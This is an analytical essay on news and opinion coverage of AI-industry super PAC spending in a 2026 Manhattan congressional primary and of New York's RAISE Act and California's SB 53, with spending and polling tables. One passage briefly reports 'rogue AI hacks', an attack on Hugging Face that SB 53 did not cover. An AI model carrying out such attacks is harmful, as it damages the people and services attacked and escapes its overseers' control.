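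Two days after its careful description, Fortune published a much less careful one. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) presents the companies as the spenders in its headline, and its first sentence refers to "the two AI companies that had just spent $27 million". Yet the article identifies Leading the Future only as "tied to" Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz. TechCrunch made a similar mistake in the headline *AI companies are spending millions*, although the article's summary attributes the spending to a super PAC backed by tech billionaires. The summary also reports that the super PAC "is spending $125 million", which was the amount Leading the Future claimed to have raised.

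Some OpenAI employees donated to Bores's campaign while the company's president was paying for attacks on him. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which uses federal filings to follow donations and ads, people who listed OpenAI as their employer had made 21 contributions to the campaign by early June, worth $57,500. Google's employees had given $73,800 and Anthropic's $186,000.

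The personal money on Anthropic's side was larger, and it could legally go to elections. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and that five other employees had given more than $2 million in total. Public First had given Jobs and Democracy PAC $4.05 million by the end of September. Comparing Brockman with Amodei would have been more accurate than comparing their companies. But the Examiner's story refers to Lasher's victory, so this information became public too late for primary voters.

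Most of the money for Jobs and Democracy PAC is harder to trace. About three quarters of the $20.7 million it had raised by the end of September came from Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. The nonprofit said it had raised $80 million as of June 30, when Anthropic had contributed only $20 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Citation Needed's description of the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic therefore looks doubtful, unless much of the rest came from people at the company.

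Vlasto used the connection to attack Bores, telling The Verge (2026) that Bores was "bought and sold by Anthropic" and had three super PACs funded by the company, "its investors, executives, and their allies". The funding claim is broad enough to be largely true. But Vlasto treats outside support as proof of control when he calls Bores "bought and sold", though Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act before any of these groups existed.

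Transformer, which was generally sympathetic to AI safety rules, also criticized the groups supporting Bores. Its article *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* objected to their use of a nonprofit with undisclosed donors. It noted that Leading the Future funds a similar group, Build American AI, but not as its main tool for influencing elections. It also raised the close ties between Bores's campaign and Dream NYC, a super PAC that had received a large early donation from an Anthropic employee.

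### What both sides spent

In February, Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) accurately described Bores as a candidate under attack who was getting a little help. By June, his supporters were spending far more than his attackers. The table combines figures from Bloomberg, *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* in the newsletter Transformer, an early June version of the tracker, and Nguyen's story on the day of the primary.

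| Date in 2026 | Against Bores | For Bores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 19 | $1.1 million | $450,000 | Bloomberg |
| March | $1.95 million | $602,208 | Transformer |
| Early June | $4.17 million | $5.50 million | Transformer |
| June 23 | $8.15 million | $19.4 million | Nguyen |

Nearly two thirds of the money was spent in the last few weeks. Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending alone rose from about $3 million to $15 million. When Transformer revealed the restriction on Anthropic's gift, it warned that Public First might prove to be "a paper tiger", but the network spent almost twice as much on this race as Leading the Future.

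Leading the Future also spent less than it had threatened. Bores (2026) wrote in The Nation that the group first promised to spend "millions" against him and three weeks later raised this to at least $10 million. Many stories had used the $10 million pledge to show how much danger he was in. The final figure was $8.15 million, which was still enormous for a primary.

Some headlines were out of date by the primary. That morning, The New Republic published *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026), whose title ends "to Tank This NY Democrat". By then the groups supporting Bores, which also had donors from the AI industry, had spent more than twice as much as the group attacking him. A reader who saw only the headline would have thought the industry was overwhelming Bores with attack ads.

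Other outlets included both sides but used a conflict frame. The Associated Press titled its 2026 story *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, and The Guardian's *New York City House primary emerges as key battleground* quoted the phrase "AI civil war". This frame described the spending fairly, but it left the impression that the candidates disagreed about AI as sharply as the donors did.

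Reported totals for the race range from about $21 million to nearly $28 million, partly because reporters counted different groups. Nguyen's total of $27.83 million includes You Can Push Back and Dream NYC. Stan gives about $23 million for Leading the Future and Public First alone, matching Transformer's tracker. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives $21.3 million for the same two networks. Rogelberg's headline attributes the whole $27 million to Anthropic and OpenAI, although some of it came from Larsen's group.

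### The result

Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, won the primary with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent, according to the unofficial count in PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, was third with 11 percent. George Conway, a former Republican known for criticizing Trump, received 6 percent.

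Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He too spoke as if the companies had paid for the campaign, and Rogelberg centered her opening on the line without correcting it.

Some coverage treated the result as a success for the super PAC. City & State (2026) opened by listing the night's winners as the West Side of Manhattan, former mayor Michael Bloomberg, "Open AI" and Lasher. The Washington Examiner wrote that Think Big's spending had ended up "helping" Lasher win. Others thought the campaign had failed. Axios warned in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that the race "isn't a simple tale of AI super PAC money yielding results", and quoted Nathan Calvin of Encode, who argued that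 the attacks had nearly put Bores in Congress.

### Did the money work?

Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he lost by only four points. Even a small effect from $8 million of advertising against him could have decided a race that close. Nobody can rule this out from the available evidence.

But Lasher had other advantages that would have made him a strong candidate without AI money. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) reported that Hochul and the retiring congressman Jerry Nadler supported him, and that Bloomberg had spent $10 million to help him. That is more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* described a campaign about his long experience in Democratic politics, housing and affordability.

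Prediction markets already had Lasher as the clear favorite in March, when Leading the Future had spent less than $2 million. This suggests that Bores was not on course to win before the attacks, though betting prices are weak evidence in a primary with many undecided voters. The groups supporting Bores had also outspent his attackers by more than two to one, so advertising money alone does not explain his loss.

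Lasher's record casts even more doubt on City & State's description of OpenAI as a winner. Leading the Future opposed Bores because of the RAISE Act, but voters instead chose a co-sponsor of the same act. The super PAC may have preferred Lasher because he had emphasized AI less, or because he would know less about it than Bores, a former engineer. But the result alone doesn't show what the industry gained in Congress.

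The more plausible benefit was deterrence. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that these campaigns are partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". Whoever won in Manhattan, a cautious legislator elsewhere might decide that sponsoring an AI bill was not worth facing $8 million of attack ads. But Public First showed that a sponsor could also attract $15 million in support. Politicians rarely admit to dropping a bill for such reasons, and no outlet identified one who had done so because of Bores's defeat.

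Rogelberg relied on Kovacevich for nearly all of her analysis. Kovacevich thought that Public First had failed too, because it wanted to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation, and he traced the whole contest to Anthropic's support for state laws. The article described his organization, the Chamber of Progress, as left-of-center and mentioned that he used to work for Google. It didn't mention that the group had asked Newsom to veto SB 53, so readers didn't know that Kovacevich had taken a side in the same argument.

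### Did it backfire?

The theory that the attacks would instead help Bores predates the first ad. On the day Leading the Future named him as a target, The Tech Oversight Project (2025) issued a press release saying the attacks would "Bolster Bores' Reputation as AI Safety Champion". The advocacy group, which supported the RAISE Act, was expressing a hope more than reporting a finding.

After the primary, Calvin told Axios that Bores had been "polling in the single digits before Leading the Future got involved". Axios cited no poll to support this, and did not mention that Encode had campaigned for state AI laws or that OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin the year before. No published independent poll from before November 2025 seems to confirm Calvin's figure. The 2026 polls are informative, but most have problems.

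| Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action, March | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Leading the Future, March | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| Conway's campaign, March | 11% | Not reported | 25% | Not reported |
| Emerson College, mid-May | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% |
| AARP, June, voters aged 50 and over | 21% | 32% | 9% | 13% |
| Result, June 23 | 35% | 39% | 11% | 6% |

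The March figures come from Transformer's article on the rival polls. Each super PAC network had paid for a poll that made its own spending look effective. Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, said Bores was still leading after nearly $2 million of attacks, while Leading the Future's poll put him third. Transformer handled this well by printing both and adding a poll from Conway's campaign, which agreed with Leading the Future's about Bores. Conway was a rival candidate, but he had less reason than the super PACs to prove anything about AI ads.

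The best poll, which Emerson College Polling conducted for the television station PIX11 on May 16 and 17, showed Lasher two points ahead of Bores, within the 4.8-point margin of error, with 32 percent undecided. Bores had nearly doubled his support while under attack if he was really at 11 percent in March, but his support had not changed if Public First's poll was right.

Both stories are compatible with a backlash, but neither proves one. Voters were still learning who the candidates were, and support for Schlossberg was falling. Lasher, without publicity from an AI super PAC, rose as much as Bores in Public First's numbers and much more in Leading the Future's. Bores was also benefiting from favorable ads by then, and the polls cannot separate their effect from that of voters' dislike of the attacks.

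Lasher led by two points in Emerson's poll and by 11 in a June poll by AARP (2026), an organization for older Americans. The two are not directly comparable because AARP asked only likely voters aged 50 and over, which PoliticsNY's *NY-12* (2026) noted in its headline. Nguyen, by contrast, wrote on the day of the primary that there had been no new public poll since Emerson's, apart from some that used data from prediction markets.

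Most of the advertising on both sides came after Emerson's poll, which found a two-point gap. The final gap was four points. Counting only from early June, about $14 million more in support for Bores and $4 million more in attacks seem to have left the contest roughly where it was. They may have canceled each other out, or neither may have had much effect. Any outlet that reported a clear effect in either direction went beyond what the numbers support.

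Calvin's theory has better support as a claim about attention than as one about votes. Nguyen quoted Lis Smith, a Democratic strategist, as saying that Bores "wasn't exactly a well-known quantity" before the super PAC made him a target. Bores used the announcement to raise money the same morning. The attacks also drew in Public First, which might otherwise have had no particular reason to spend $15 million in Manhattan. At the end of June, Public First's nonprofit said it had raised $20 million in ten days, which its organizers credited to a backlash against Leading the Future's spending.

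Calvin also argued that Leading the Future had not celebrated the defeat because it knew it was not responsible. Vlasto had told Axios only that the group would continue to support candidates who favored national rules. His restraint is consistent with Calvin's explanation, but there are other possible reasons for it. For example, celebrating would have been awkward because the winner had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and had just rebuked the AI companies from the podium.

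Before the votes came in, Nguyen wrote that a defeat for Bores "might not be solely due to his position on AI", but that a victory would be "a clear sign" that supporting AI safety could help a candidate. This test was uneven, because a victory would have had just as many possible causes, including $19.4 million of outside support. Her own article cites The New Yorker's finding that voters in the district were just as concerned about affordability, Israel, Trump and the future of the Democratic Party.

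National polling also suggests that few people choose a candidate because of AI. Rogelberg cites research by David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other. Manhattan Democrats who had seen months of ads about AI may have cared more than the average American. But the candidates in first and second place had both sponsored the same law, so a voter who cared only about AI regulation had no obvious reason to prefer either.

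### After the midterms

Reporters returned to the race in the autumn because the super PACs had become more cautious. On October 29, Sledge reported in The Intercept, based on election filings, that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, more than 40 percent of it on Bores. Only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Sledge suggested that the history of AI money in the midterms "may turn out to be the story of a single race", one that had made the industry step back.

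The reason for this striking spending pattern is less certain. The experts Sledge interviewed mainly blamed public anger about data centers and jobs, which would have grown regardless of what happened in Manhattan. Leading the Future did not comment. Sledge identified the group's backers as OpenAI's president and investors in the company, and explained that Anthropic's gifts could not be used on elections. This precision made the article more reliable than its headline about "AI" trying to buy the midterms.

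Bores told Sledge that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). His claim was more modest than Calvin's, and as a defeated candidate he had a reason to find some good in the result. Bot Mutiny also reported The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group alleged broke federal disclosure rules. Reporters had spent months examining the super PAC's donors, but the recipients of its money could be just as hard to identify.

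Two days after the election, Stan reported in The Next Web that Leading the Future had lost the competitive race on which it spent the most. It had spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican in South Carolina's Senate election, and the Democrat won. Most Republicans backed by either AI network had also lost their close races. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own Republicans had lost too, and a Democratic victory in South Carolina suggests a swing against Republicans that went well beyond AI.

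OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. This was more surprising than anything the super PACs said about themselves because Altman is Brockman's colleague, but he did not say whether the ads had failed to move voters or had made the industry less popular. Stan called the Manhattan primary the biggest fight of the cycle and gave it one short paragraph. That paragraph mentioned that the man who beat Bores had "also campaigned on AI safety", which City & State's opening on the night of the primary had left out.

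## Opinion pages

Most opinion writers who argued about SB 53 and the RAISE Act did so before the governors decided whether to sign the bills. They wrote mainly for political magazines, specialist sites and local papers. No editorial on either law has turned up in The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post, the New York Post or the Daily News, though paywalls make such pieces easy to miss. The Los Angeles Times (2024) ran an opinion piece on SB 1047 shortly before the veto, but it is unclear whether the paper's editorial board took a position on SB 53.

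### Paperwork and harm

Two days after Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Albergotti (2025) warned in Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that a modest reporting law could become much more burdensome. He took his main comparison from OpenAI, which had told lawmakers that they might be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, California's 1970 environmental review law, looked like a simple requirement but led to long court battles that now delay housing and much else.

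Below the column, Semafor quoted a Chamber of Progress analyst who complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". This description is fair, because the law fines large developers for breaking its rules and not for the harm their models cause.

But the Chamber had also opposed SB 1047, which did create liability for harm, so it wasn't asking for liability to be added to SB 53. A law that applies only after a catastrophe is also too late to protect the victims. And the paperwork may matter in court, because, as Transformer pointed out, published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as "reasonable care" when somebody sues a developer under other laws.

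The comparison with CEQA is weaker than it looks, because private groups can sue under CEQA, which is how it came to delay so much building, while only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. Albergotti's argument is stronger if he meant that later legislators might add to the law. He also wrote that AI companies opposed the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta had registered no position, and he mentioned Anthropic's support only in a separate section for disagreement.

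City Journal's *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) argued against the RAISE Act on the grounds that the danger of AI-assisted weapons comes from access to the materials, and that companies increasingly prevent misuse with filters and monitoring outside the model. It concluded that a law aimed at models would produce compliance more than safety. However, the bill called for "reasonable protections and procedures" from developers without saying that these had to be inside the model, so a company could have counted its filters as protections.

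The author also asked several AI models how many hours a developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Even the highest figure is less than a year and a half of one person's work, which is a small burden for a company that has spent over $100 million on computing power. The author took the wide range as a sign that the law's costs were unpredictable, but the chatbots may just be bad at estimating such costs. The article appeared the day before the State Senate passed the bill, and it described audits, whistleblower protections and percentage-based fines that were not in the version the Senate passed.

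In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the libertarian Reason Foundation welcomed SB 53 as better than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047. But it worried that the summaries of internal risk assessments, which large developers must file every three months even when nothing has changed, could become routine paperwork that hides the useful information. The foundation thought the law's value would depend on whether the state analyzed what it received. The first public summary of incident reports, due in 2027, should give some indication of whether it does.

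### Leaving it to Congress

Greenhut suggested in *Newsom Goes Easy on AI — for Now*, a column in the conservative magazine The American Spectator, that Congress should "disarm these meddlesome state legislatures". He argued that California's market is so large that its technology rules become national ones, which lets the state's legislators make policy for people who never voted for them. Most of the column concerns AB 1064, a vetoed bill on children's use of chatbots. It never names SB 53, so it is better evidence of his views on state AI laws in general than on SB 53.

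The op-ed *NY's AI laws won't work. We need a national framework*, which addressed both laws, argued that policymakers with national security expertise should handle questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The argument has some merit, since state officials have to understand the reports they receive. But neither state asks its officials to design safeguards against such weapons, because the companies write their own plans.

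The most detailed version was Frazier's (2025) *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, published by the legal site Lawfare. He thought terms such as "reasonable" and "appropriately" were too vague, given that researchers had not agreed on what good safeguards were. State judges with little training in AI would have to decide what these terms meant, and later courts might feel bound by their early mistakes. He also expected that a short-staffed attorney general would go after smaller labs, which have weaker legal teams, and that this would strengthen the largest ones.

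Salib (2025) answered him on the same site two weeks later in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*. Salib accepted many of the criticisms but said they would apply to almost any law, since all laws contain some vague terms and all regulators are short of resources. He also argued that a first state law on catastrophic risk could not conflict with others, because there were none. He added that other states could copy it, and that if they wrote incompatible rules instead, Congress could still override those rules.

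Salib was right that states would copy one another, but he expected them to follow New York, and New York followed California instead. Frazier had complained that there were too few qualified auditors. Salib could have more easily replied that legislators had dropped the audit requirement before the bill passed, but he repeated the mistaken claim that the law required audits.

Most supporters of the state laws agreed that a federal law would be better. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores wrote that Congress should set standards and that states must act until it does. The main disagreement was over what should happen in the meantime. Frazier wanted states to wait, but Salib thought waiting would leave the country with no rules, because the Trump administration opposed AI safety regulation and Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state laws.

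Some writers replied on constitutional grounds. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* reproduces an essay that cites the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government. The essay concedes that its opponents will call AI interstate commerce, which Congress may regulate, and predicts years of lawsuits. Wiener was more cautious in The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. He said Congress usually overrides state law as part of a comprehensive scheme of its own, and called it "a legal question" whether Congress could ban state rules without replacing them.

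The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, treated preemption as a favor to rich technology investors. OpenAI asked Newsom to accept its European commitments in August, before the bill passed, but the article reports that it asked "now that the law is on the books". The article also uses the suicide of a 16-year-old ChatGPT user to defend laws on extreme risks, although a single death falls far short of SB 53's definition of a catastrophe.

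After Hochul signed the RAISE Act, think tanks disagreed about whether it and California's law formed a patchwork. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) objected that New York had set different "thresholds, triggers, and oversight assumptions" from California's. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that the act "harmonizes directly with existing rules". Carnegie has the stronger case on which companies are covered, since the agreed text uses California's computing and revenue thresholds. The Center for Data Innovation is right that the reporting deadlines differ, and New York's new office could add other differences through its rules.

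### Too weak

Few op-eds argued mainly that the laws were too weak. One exception, Luskin's Tech Policy Press article on whistleblowers, dealt with only one section of SB 53. The criticism appeared more often in news analysis, such as Edwards' article in Ars Technica, and among people already worried about catastrophic risk.

*Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is an example of the second group. It lamented the loss of an earlier draft of the New York bill ("Look at what they took from us!") and expressed doubt that the version before Hochul was clearly safer than SB 53. It also noted that California counts an event as a catastrophe at about half as many casualties as New York does. The title still suggests calling the governor, since someone can find a law inadequate and prefer it to no law.

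Supporters could answer that Newsom had just vetoed a stronger bill, so a stricter SB 53 might have been vetoed too. The Reason Foundation, writing from a different political position, answered that experts had not yet agreed on how to define dangerous AI behavior, and that disclosure would give legislators the information they needed to write better rules. It added that legislators might turn to "heavier tools" if the reports became checklists.

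Events in 2026 strengthened the critics' case. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported for the San Francisco site Mission Local that SB 53 had not covered the attack on Hugging Face, and that Wiener, the bill's author, called this a mistake. OpenAI had by then asked for a stronger law itself, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Constantin wrote that OpenAI had "opposed" SB 53, which goes further than the public record. But it is hard to maintain that the original law was sufficient when both Wiener and a company it regulates want it strengthened.

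### Modest rules now

Salib made the best case for accepting an imperfect law. He was skeptical of AI regulation in general and thought the average AI bill was horrible, so he considered it a mistake to reject an unusually careful one. He argued that critics who wanted something better had to say what it would look like and why Congress was likely to pass it. Otherwise, in his view, the choice was between the RAISE Act and either a worse law or none, and AI was advancing too fast to wait four years.

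Bores argued that competition pushes companies to cut safety testing. In his example, one company spends six months on testing, a rival spends three and launches first, and the first company then cuts its testing to keep up. He compared the RAISE Act to New York's cybersecurity laws, which require companies to protect customers' data and report breaches, and noted that Wall Street had not moved to Delaware because of them.

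The argument fits the June 2025 bill better than the version Hochul's amendment produced, because the June bill's release ban would have set a minimum for everyone. Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, a company can write a plan with only three months of testing and then follow it. Disclosure would let outsiders see the difference and perhaps shame the company, but it would not stop the race Bores described.

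Bores and Spence (2025) made a simpler appeal in their Buffalo News article, *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*. They compared the bill to building codes and asbestos inspections, and called it a safeguard that "few could criticize in good faith". Frazier, however, did criticize it in good faith. His point about courts is probably the best reply to the case for acting early, because a vague law can be hard to correct once judges have interpreted it. This is less of a problem for SB 53, which leaves judges much less to define.

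### Authors and their interests

Nearly all the outlets told readers where the authors worked. They said less about whether those employers had campaigned on the issue, and none of the author notes named a funder.

| Author and outlet | Position | Job or stake | What the outlet disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, Semafor | Warned against SB 53 | Semafor's technology editor | His job |
| Greenhut, The American Spectator | Against state AI laws | R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that has opposed such laws | His job, but not R Street's campaigning |
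| Frazier, Lawfare | Against RAISE | Director of an AI law program at the University of Texas; senior editor at Lawfare | Both jobs |
| Salib, Lawfare | For RAISE | Law professor at the University of Houston | His job |
| Bores and Spence, The Buffalo News | For RAISE | The bill's Assembly sponsor, then running for Congress; president of a public employees' union | Bores's sponsorship and Spence's job, but not Bores's candidacy |
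| Cameron Miller, amNewYork | Against RAISE | Management professor at Syracuse University | His job and a fellowship |
| Marc Alessi, Times Union | Against RAISE | Head of a business incubator association | His job |
| John Ravitz, River Journal | Against RAISE | Head of the Business Council of Westchester | His job |

The Buffalo News's omission is the most significant. Its author note called Bores a "co-sponsor" of the bill, so readers could at least tell that he was promoting his own work. But the op-ed appeared on November 14, three days before Leading the Future named him as its first target. That same week, Tech Brew (2025) described his campaign as "AI-focused". Buffalo readers could not vote for him in Manhattan, but he would have had a major achievement to campaign on if Hochul had signed the bill unchanged.

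Bores had been clearer about his legislative role in *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, a City & State piece in which he and Gounardes wrote that they had introduced the act. They also promised that it would not "establish a new regulatory entity", but the final law does establish one.

Greenhut mentioned R Street in both the column and his author note, but he did not mention its lobbying, such as *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a joint letter against the RAISE Act. A 2024 column on SB 1047 in Reason, the Reason Foundation's magazine, handled this better. Its author, who also worked for R Street, told readers that his employer had asked Newsom for a veto. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has a version of City Journal's article on its website without an author note.

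Opinion pieces could mislead readers about the bills even when readers knew the author's employer. An editor could have corrected the following three errors by checking the bills' text. In amNewYork's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*, Miller warned that developers might delay models "as they await government approval", but the RAISE Act required no such approval. In *New York needs balance in AI*, Alessi claimed that the act would burden small and medium-sized businesses that merely use AI, but it applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training. R Street Institute's *America’s AI future lies in the hands of California’s governor* incorrectly states that SB 53 lets state agencies decide whether new AI products are safe.

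The local op-eds against the RAISE Act also resembled one another. Miller and Alessi both paraphrased or quoted Hochul's remark that whoever leads in AI will lead the next era of history. Miller praised her Empire AI research program, as did Ravitz in River Journal's *As Westchester Embraces AI, The RAISE Act Threatens to Hold Us Back*, which the site labeled "User Submitted". Transformer reported that the American Innovators Network had a contract that included recruiting New Yorkers to "champion responsible AI", so editors had reason to ask contributors whether anyone had helped them. But there is no evidence that the network was involved with these three writers, and people trying to persuade a governor often quote her own words.

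### Did opinion divide by party?

Conservative magazines mostly opposed state AI laws, and The New Republic defended them. But opinions on the two bills followed political lines less closely. Bores reported that most Republicans in the New York legislature voted for the RAISE Act. Two former State Assembly members, Alessi and Ravitz, one a Democrat and the other a Republican, both wanted Hochul to reject it. The Chamber of Progress, which calls itself left-of-center, opposed SB 53, while the libertarian Reason Foundation thought it might serve as a model for other states.

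Reason Foundation was much more critical of New York's bill, objecting that the June text let the attorney general define "unreasonable risk" without further guidance from legislators. It quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had also called some of the bill's definitions "overly broad/unclear". The foundation's consistent dislike of official discretion explains both positions better than party loyalty would.

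Dean Ball is the best-known critic of SB 1047 who accepted SB 53. The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* introduced him as a prominent critic of that bill when he was at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center. According to Salib, Ball objected that the bill's requirements were unclear and that states lacked the resources to enforce them, and had called for Congress to override state AI laws. He later advised the Trump White House on AI, then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

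In September 2025 Ball called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. In Transformer, he doubted that disclosures about biological risks would make ordinary Americans trust AI companies, but added that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

The bill had changed more than Ball's views had. SB 53 included no liability for harm and required much less judgment from the state, which met several of his earlier objections. His view on whether a state should act at all also shifted somewhat. Similarly, Fei-Fei Li opposed SB 1047 and later joined the statement welcoming SB 53. R Street, however, still called the softer bill "problematic".

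Objections from the left were mostly about what the laws left out. The New Republic reported that in 2024, eight Democratic members of Congress from California had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 because it neglected discrimination, misinformation and job losses. The same objection would apply to SB 53, which is also about catastrophes. In October 2026, Gonzalez (2026), a democratic socialist in the State Senate, used *New York still needs more AI regulation* to urge Hochul to sign bills on chatbots and data centers. Hochul could sign those bills without changing the RAISE Act.

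Writers on both sides also criticized Democratic governors. Greenhut linked Newsom's mildness toward the technology industry to his presidential ambitions. In *Newsom Is Trying to Have It Both Ways on AI*, the Bloomberg columnist Smith (2026) linked Newsom's careful position on AI to a probable campaign. Reporters at Fox News and The American Prospect had portrayed Hochul as giving in to the industry. The sharpest partisan language, such as Greenhut's attack on "meddlesome" legislatures and The New Republic's on Trump and his donors, was about who should regulate AI and had little to do with safety plans or incident reports.

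## Whether coverage was calmer than for SB 1047

Some of SB 1047's critics accepted SB 53, and news headlines became milder too. Seven news organizations reported both Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 and his signing of SB 53 a year later. Five of their veto headlines mentioned controversy or opposition, and none of their signing headlines did. But reporters' choice of sources changed less, and some of the difference probably comes from comparing a veto with a signing.

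### Seven pairs of stories

The seven outlets are AP, Reuters, Bloomberg, Axios, Fortune, KQED and the Los Angeles Times. They were chosen because a search found a story from each outlet on each decision, so the comparison is illustrative and doesn't represent the press as a whole. Bloomberg is the loosest match because its SB 53 story comes from its legal news service, Bloomberg Law.

Some 2024 stories look newer than they are, so anyone repeating the exercise should check dates. Myrow's (2024) *California could be the first state to require standards* covered the passage of SB 1047 for NPR. The website of KUNM, a public radio station in New Mexico, dates the story December 6, 2026, but the page's data show it was last changed on August 30, 2024. A reader could easily mistake it for news of another bill.

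Reuters' *California governor vetoes contentious AI safety bill* (2024) and Bloomberg's *Gavin Newsom Blocks Contentious AI Safety Bill in California* (2024) both called SB 1047 "contentious". Axios called it "controversial", as did Brice (2024) in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, a Fortune story whose headline adds that the tech industry had called the bill "an innovation killer". The Los Angeles Times named Silicon Valley as the opponent. A year later, Reuters' *California's Newsom signs law requiring AI safety disclosures* (2025) mentioned only the new disclosure requirement, and the headline on Gutierrez's story in the Los Angeles Times called SB 53 a "transparency bill prioritizing safety".

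AP's and KQED's coverage changed less. ABC News ran AP's veto story under the headline *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, which doesn't mention the dispute. AP called both bills "landmark". KQED's headline *California Blinks* suggests that Newsom lost his nerve, and its SB 53 headline about "tech industry tastes" is nearly as pointed.

The table lists the people quoted in each story. For SB 53, the Reuters row also uses the longer version of the story, *California's Newsom signs law requiring AI safety disclosures* (Godoy, 2025), which added the bill's history and a quote from Anthropic.

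| Outlet | Veto of SB 1047: headline and opening | Signing of SB 53: headline and opening | Quoted in 2024 | Quoted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | "First-in-nation"; a "landmark bill" | "Landmark"; bioweapons and bank systems | Newsom, Wiener, Daniel Kokotajlo (formerly of OpenAI), Pelosi, the Future of Privacy Forum | Newsom, Anthropic, Wiener |
| Reuters | "Contentious"; a "hotly contested" bill | "Requiring AI safety disclosures"; the duty to disclose | Newsom, in the opening | Newsom, Anthropic |
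| Bloomberg | "Contentious"; "one of the most comprehensive policies" | "First-in-US"; the duty to disclose | Newsom, in the opening | Nobody in the opening |
| Axios | "Controversial"; a "landmark" bill | "Major"; transparency measures | Newsom, Google, OpenAI, Pelosi, Wiener, Accountable Tech | Newsom, Wiener, Jack Clark of Anthropic |
| Fortune (Brice; Nolan) | "Controversial"; "fierce debate" | "Landmark"; a "significant step" | Newsom, Wiener, Musk | Newsom, Encode, Clark, OpenAI, Meta, Miles Brundage, Collin McCune, Thomas Woodside |
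| KQED | "California Blinks"; an "11th hour decision" | "Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes"; openness about safety measures | Wiener, Newsom, Gary Marcus, a political scientist, Lofgren | Newsom, Wiener, Clark, Meta, Encode, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group |
| Los Angeles Times | "Opposed by Silicon Valley"; protocols to prevent catastrophes | "Transparency bill prioritizing safety"; public disclosure | Newsom, Wiener, a letter from Hollywood figures, the Chamber of Progress | Newsom, Wiener, the Chamber of Progress |

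The openings changed much as the headlines did. Brice began with a debate about whether the bill would "save human lives or crush AI advancement". AP called the veto a "major blow" to efforts to control the industry and later "another win" for big tech companies, framing it as a conflict with a loser and a winner. Most SB 53 stories began with what companies must disclose. AP's began with bioweapons, so its opening was calm about the politics but alarming about the technology.

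Some other outlets covered SB 53 less mildly. The Verge opened *SB 53, the landmark AI transparency bill, is now law in California* by saying the bill "has divided AI companies", and The New York Times predicted an escalating "war" between the industry and the states. Adding those two outlets to the 2025 column would have made the contrast with 2024 less clear.

The veto stories were also less independent of one another than they look. KQED and the Los Angeles Times explained what SB 1047 required using the same 30-plus consecutive words, so at least one of them was using someone else's text.

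### Sources and attention

The people quoted are easiest to compare in the stories from AP, Axios, Fortune, KQED and the Los Angeles Times. Not counting Newsom, four of the five stories on the SB 1047 veto quote an opponent of the bill, and three of the five on the SB 53 signing quote someone from a firm or group that disliked SB 53. This is a much smaller change than the one in the headlines.

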